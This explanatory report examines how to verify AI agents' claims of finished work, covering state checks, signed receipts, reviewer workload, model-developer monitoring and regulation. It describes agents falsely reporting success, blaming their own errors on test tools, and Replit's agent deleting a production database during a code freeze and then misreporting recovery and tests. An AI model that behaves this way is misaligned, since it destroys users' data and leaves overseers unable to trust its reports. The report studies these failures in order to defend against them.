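*StructAgent* (2026) describes a system that treats an agent's "done" as a proposal, which a separate auditor then checks. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. When it first announced that it had finished, the auditor reread the 21 cells, found cities in only eight and sent the agent back to work. The auditor accepted the task once all 21 cells contained a city. An agent without this check left many cells blank and pasted a search query into one of them.

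A filled cell can still contain the wrong city, so the result depends on what the check tests. The same applies to the 12 databases.

| State check | What it rules out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage contains 12 files with the right names | A backup that wrote no file | An empty file, or one from last week |
| Each file has tonight's date and a plausible size | Most empty and old files | Damaged contents |
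| Each file's checksum matches the one calculated when the backup was made | Damage during copying or storage | A backup that was faulty from the start |
| Each backup restores into a test database | A file that cannot be restored | Missing tables or rows |
| Queries on the restored copy match the original at the time of the backup | Most missing or wrong data | Errors that the queries don't cover, or a later deletion of the file |

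Even the first check, that each file exists, makes success much easier to confirm. As before, suppose 10% of backups fail, and assume that one failure in ten leaves a file that looks fine but cannot be restored. The chance that a given backup has a file is then 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91. If the coordinator ignores the reports and finds all 12 files, the chance that all 12 backups are usable is (0.90 / 0.91)¹², or about 88%. In the earlier example, that chance was only 52% after 12 reports of success.

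Restoring every backup would be more reliable, but it takes time and computing power. A company could instead restore three randomly chosen databases each night. If one backup is persistently faulty, it has a 25% chance of being in the sample on any night, so the company has a 90% chance of finding the fault within eight nights. Until it finds the fault, the company might rely on a backup it cannot use.

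Whoever runs the check also has to verify the outcome of the whole task, because a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still leave the task unfinished. In the backup example, that means confirming that a usable copy exists, not only that the command ran. When *RUIBench* told agents about failed actions, the share of failed episodes that ended with a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75% but did not increase the number of tasks the robots completed.

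An agent that writes its own test can set the wrong standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that an agent running on the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its checks but blamed it on something outside its work, such as a defect in its test program.

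*Bounded Loops* (2026) uses a check that the agent cannot alter to determine whether a task is complete. This prevents the agent from approving its own work, but the check can still accept bad work. The developer has to measure how often that happens, for example by deleting one backup and damaging another to see whether the check detects the problems.

### Receipts

When a coordinator can't query a system itself, it can ask for a receipt issued by that system. A storage service might return a signed statement with the file's name, size, checksum and arrival time. The signature prevents the subagent from changing the statement on its way to the coordinator.

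A signed receipt can settle a claim only if it records everything the claim depends on. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined whether different kinds of evidence leave only one possible answer about each of 12 claims from evaluations of agents that take part in transactions. Final scores, transcripts and generic signed receipts settled none of the claims. Receipts designed for these claims settled all 12, and removing any one of 13 groups of fields left at least one claim unsettled.

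The perfect score is expected from a format built around the claims being tested, so the failure of generic receipts is more informative. For the twelfth backup, a receipt for "one file, 40 GB" would not show which database the file came from. A useful receipt has to identify the database, the time of the copy and the storage location, and include a checksum that the coordinator can compare with an independent one.

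Receipts are easy to keep and let someone check a claim months later without access to the original system. But a coordinator about to delete old copies still needs to check the current state of storage first.

### A second party with its own access

A false report is also harder to sustain if someone else can see the result. This might explain why false successes made up only 3% of failures in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, such as fixing a device, but 45–47% in airline and retail, where the simulated customer cannot check the outcome. Advani calls the telecom setup dual control. The agents also failed less often in telecom, so the ratio is even larger across all runs, with false successes in about 0.4% of telecom runs and roughly 10% of runs in the other two.

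A second party could have this effect because, if the agent says the phone works and the customer replies that it doesn't, the agent has to continue or admit failure. But Advani does not claim that dual control caused the difference. The benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways. For instance, agents may use different words for a repaired phone than for a refund, which would affect labels that came from a phrase search. A better experiment would let the simulated airline customer see the booking and keep everything else the same.

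For the backups, the second party could be an agent or program with its own read-only access to storage. It should list the files itself, because a reviewer that receives the subagent's listing relies on the same source of information as the subagent. Sharing a source was the main cause of wrong approvals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

### How multi-agent systems skip verification

A multi-agent system can have a verifier and still not check its work properly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on a close reading of 150 transcripts. In the April 2025 version, skipped, incomplete or incorrect verification accounted for 13.48% of the failures. Many verifiers did only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled, without testing whether it did what the user had asked.

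Adding a check of the overall objective to ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a software company, raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The models behind these systems are now old, so the size of the gain may differ with newer ones, but the result shows that a check against the original request can find problems that lower-level checks miss.

"Incorrect verification" is a broad label, however. Wang and colleagues applied it to 44 of their 95 failed runs and found five kinds of original error among them. In some runs, the verifier should have checked where an invented fact came from, while in others it should have noticed that the team was working on the wrong task. The researchers also estimated which controls could have caught each error.

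| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A required source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |

These are a language model's judgments about past runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, and Advani's results show that a judge with access to the evidence may not use it. The figure for tests is low partly because most of the tasks were questions to answer. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so a state check often had no changed record to inspect.

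### Work without a cheap state check

A code review ends with a list of findings, but nothing in the environment records the defects the agent missed. A program can count the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, but an agent can open a file without noticing the error in it.

Planting defects is a more direct test. Suppose a company hides 15 known defects in the code and the agent reports 12 of them. The best estimate is that the agent finds 80% of such defects, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 96%. The estimate also applies only to defects that resemble the planted ones. Someone has to create the planted defects and remove them afterwards.

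In a literature search, a program can easily confirm that each cited paper exists and contains the quoted passage. Confirming that the agent has not missed an important paper is much harder, and agents are poor at judging when they have searched enough. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study, SeekBench, found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. Another study found that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for the decisive fact.

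*SearchAtlas* (2026) uses the transcript to measure how many of a question's conditions the agent's searches covered and whether the agent used remembered facts without looking them up. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) has a program, rather than the model, decide when to stop searching. The method breaks a question into requirements joined by if-then rules. After the evidence is linked to the requirements, the program applies the rules to determine whether the answer follows or a particular requirement is still open. An open requirement becomes the subject of the next search.

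To test this method, the researchers made a second version of questions by deleting the evidence needed to answer them from the collection, then searching again to confirm it was gone. An agent that still claims to have found the answer is certainly wrong about its evidence. This works because the researchers control the whole collection. On the open web, nobody can list every relevant document, so a claim like "I found all the important papers" cannot be fully checked.

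An agent can still make narrower, verifiable claims about which databases it searched, on what date and with which terms, how many results it opened, and where it stopped. A program can check each claim against the search logs, and a person can repeat the search.

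## What reaches the people who approve and oversee the work

A storage check protects a company only if its result reaches the person who decides what happens next. Suppose each of the 12 backup subagents fills in a status field, a dashboard counts the fields, and a manager must approve deleting the old copies. Because of the false report about the twelfth backup, the dashboard shows "12 of 12 complete" in green. The approval request repeats that line. The manager approves, and the system records the manager's name and the time in an audit log.

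### A true log of a false report

Every entry in the audit record is accurate, but it is easy to read more into the entries than they contain.

| Log entry | What it establishes | What a reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14, subagent 12 returned "success" | The subagent sent this message | The backup worked |
| 02:20, job status set to "complete" | The reports satisfied the coordinator's completion rule | Storage contains 12 files |
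| 09:05, manager approved deletion | Someone with the right to approve did so | Someone looked at the backups |

A company can sign each log entry so that nobody can change it later, but signing doesn't check whether the agent's report was true. An auditor who finds a year of nightly "success" entries knows only that the subagents reported success.

A more useful record would keep the report and the check in separate fields. The check field would hold what a person or program read from storage, and when. It would stay empty if nobody checked, so the auditor could count the unchecked reports.

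Romanchuk and Bondar point out a similar problem with approvals, which leave the same entry in the record whether the reviewer inspected the work or only saw a green light. A system could also log which files the reviewer opened and for how long, although people, like agents, can open a file without reading it.

The approval request can also be improved. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt that tells the model to finish all the work it is already allowed to do before it asks for approval, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". For the backups, the request could include a fresh listing of the files in storage. The same prompt tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings about "hypothetical risk", so a developer who uses it should test that the model still mentions a timeout, which is a real problem.

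### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to change anything.

The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, but according to Lemkin, it also said that a rollback could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had misreported software test results.

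Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases. Lemkin's posts are the main source for what the agent told him.

The rollback claim was easy to test, and Lemkin had a strong reason to test it and only one project to look after. Someone who receives hundreds of reports a day can't check each one this way.

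### The responsibility vacuum

In a January 2026 paper about that situation, Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish two things a reviewer needs, authority and capacity. A reviewer has authority over a decision if the organization recognizes them as the person who makes it. They have capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it.

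A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D if D has taken effect and nobody has both:

Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)),

where E stands for any person or other entity that might be responsible. The paper limits this to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake is expensive, such as a payment or the release of new software.

If something goes wrong, an investigation can fail to settle on who is to blame. The reviewer relied on automated checks, the checks relied on the agent's status field, and the coordinator had confirmed only that the agent followed the protocol. Although each part did its job, nobody who approved the decision understood it.

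Reviewers can understand everything they approve if the number of decisions needing approval each day is no more than the number they can properly check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the decisions exceed a certain multiple of that number, which depends on the work and the reviewers, approval rests on proxies, such as a green light or the agent's own summary.

Suppose agents submit 400 reports a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking all of them would take 67 hours. Three reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on this have 18 hours, so the work would take 3.7 times the time available. They could properly check 108 reports, or 27%. If they had to approve all 400, they would have 2.7 minutes for each.

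Romanchuk and Bondar describe the change at the threshold as abrupt, because a reviewer with too little time for each decision can't understand any of them. This assumes reviewers divide their time evenly. The three reviewers could instead check 108 reports properly and mark the other 292 as unchecked. Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by assuming that every decision needs individual approval and that the organization puts speed ahead of thoroughness. Many companies may well work that way, but they can change these practices.

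Capacity requires access to the original evidence, such as the code or the execution logs, as well as time. The manager who sees only "12 of 12 complete" can't verify the twelfth backup, however much time they have. For that manager, H is zero, and hiring more managers with the same dashboard would not raise it.

The paper contains no data. Romanchuk and Bondar state that their conclusion follows from the assumptions and "does not require empirical validation". That is fair as a point of logic, because agents can always produce more decisions than a fixed number of people can check. But we would need measurements to know how many organizations meet the assumptions, or how far G can exceed H before reviewers stop looking at the work.

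### Whether more automated checks make it worse

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that adding automated checks widens the gap. They discuss continuous integration, in which a program builds and tests each change to a piece of software. They argue that reviewers under time pressure rely on whatever signals are quickest to check, so they read less of the code when there are more passing checks. Over time, reviewers also get out of the habit of reading it, which lowers H even if the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same.

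This seems plausible for a check that only repeats what an agent wrote, but a state check reads the environment, so a pass is evidence about the work. To compare the two checks, suppose that 20 of the 400 daily reports (5%) are false and that reviewers recognize every false report they inspect. Suppose also that any automated check reassures them so much that they inspect only 20 reports a day instead of 108.

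| Setup | False reports the check catches | False reports the reviewers find | False reports that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated check | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| A check that reads the status field | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| A storage check that catches 90% | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The check on the status field makes matters worse, as the paper predicts. The storage check cuts missed reports from 15 to 2, even though the reviewers have almost stopped looking. If they stopped completely, a check that caught more than 27% of the false reports would still improve on the original arrangement.

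Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that they are concerned with responsibility, not the number of errors. By their definition, a manager who approves because a check passed has not verified anything, however good the check is. This matters for questions the check doesn't cover. A storage check can confirm that 12 usable files exist, but not whether the company is legally required to keep the old copies. For completion reports, though, I think the better measure is how many false ones pass, and good state checks reduce that number.

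Romanchuk and Bondar list three options. An organization can limit the agents' output to what people can check, which is 108 reports a day in the example. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of for each decision. Or it can accept liability for the results and let the system decide, though they say the legal framework for this is largely undeveloped. The second option looks the most practical for completion reports, because a person can be responsible for a batch's error rate without reading every report in it.

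### What a random sample can show

To estimate that error rate, reviewers can check a random sample. If a share p of reports is false and they check n of them, then

P(at least one false report in the sample) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty checks take ten hours, so the three reviewers can do them every day and have eight hours left.

The sample shows that there is a problem, but it doesn't find every case. On an average day, the 60 checks would find three of the 20 false reports and miss the other 17. Finding three false reports in 60 checks is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Rarer problems need larger samples. If only 1% of reports were false, the reviewers would need about 300 checks, or almost three days of their time, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

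Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard for a single decision with serious consequences. Reid and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting decisions by risk, with automated rules for minor, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or unusual ones. If 40 of the 400 reports precede an irreversible action, such as deleting old backups, the reviewers could check all 40 in 6 hours and 40 minutes and a sample of 60 others in 10 hours, within their 18 hours. The sorting must not depend on the agent's own description of the risk, because a mistaken agent could cause its report to be put in the wrong group.

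The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every false report they look at. Reid and colleagues give several reasons they might not. People tend to trust automated output, especially when it is usually right, and repeated requests wear down their attention until approval becomes a reflex. They can also lose the skills to judge the work. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, partly to keep those skills alive.

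An organization can estimate what share of false reports its reviewers miss by planting some among the real ones. If it plants 20 and the reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is roughly 70%. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one false report in a sample of 60 falls from 95% to 88%. Reid and colleagues recommend running these tests under the normal workload, because a reviewer who does well with plenty of time may do badly at the end of a long queue.

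They also suggest setting a fixed limit on each reviewer's load and recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers overrule the system. When the queue exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is a practical way to keep G below H, but it works only if the organization accepts the delay.

### Monitoring by the company that makes the model

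The developer of a model can also monitor what its agents do for customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that it would monitor for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers used the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated system checks the agent's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user intended, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes.

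The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each action for approval. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can raise an alert but can't link separate requests into one run or pause that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehavior and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

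A false completion report would probably not trigger a pause. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" as an example of misaligned behavior that is usually low in severity, and the automatic pauses are for potentially high-severity problems. Like any transcript check, the monitor also can't look in the customer's storage system.

Low-severity flags are hard to act on because there are so many of them. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. It received flags at severity 1 or 2, which cover various kinds of misbehavior, on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400. If each flag took ten minutes to review, one person could get through the 34 serious ones in under six hours, but the others would take more than 1,200 hours.

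OpenAI regards better training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements in its final response about four times as often as Astra. These included false reports of completed actions and of verification. OpenAI doesn't expect the same rates in real use.

### What rules and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The requirements would not normally cover an agent that backs up a shop's databases.

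The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that these dates apply to the organizations that use such systems as well as the companies that provide them. The rules generally apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

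Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles require a company to keep a record that an agent reported success, but not to check whether the report was true.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people in charge must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

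A reviewer who knows about automation bias still has only 2.7 minutes per report. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is part of that context, and the organization that uses the system largely controls it.

Article 14 requires people to check a system's output in one area. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The Act has no comparable rule for an agent's claim that it has finished a task.

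The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It announced plans for voluntary industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative did not require anyone to keep or check completion reports, though the work on identity could help investigators establish which agent made a claim.

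Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organizations define points at which a person must approve an agent's action, and that they review whether this oversight is effective. This goes beyond storing the records, but the framework does not require anyone to check each report against the environment.

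The two risk reports written for the Australian government are advisory. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with how to identify and analyze risks. It also recommends controlling what agents can do, for example by requiring human approval before an agent transfers money. This delays the transfer, but the approver may still have only the agent's report on which to base the decision.

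In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest controls including a log of every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, and a check of the system's final output against the user's original request. They say the log is already mandatory under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. They leave the choice of controls to each organization, depending on the cost and on how much harm a failure could do.
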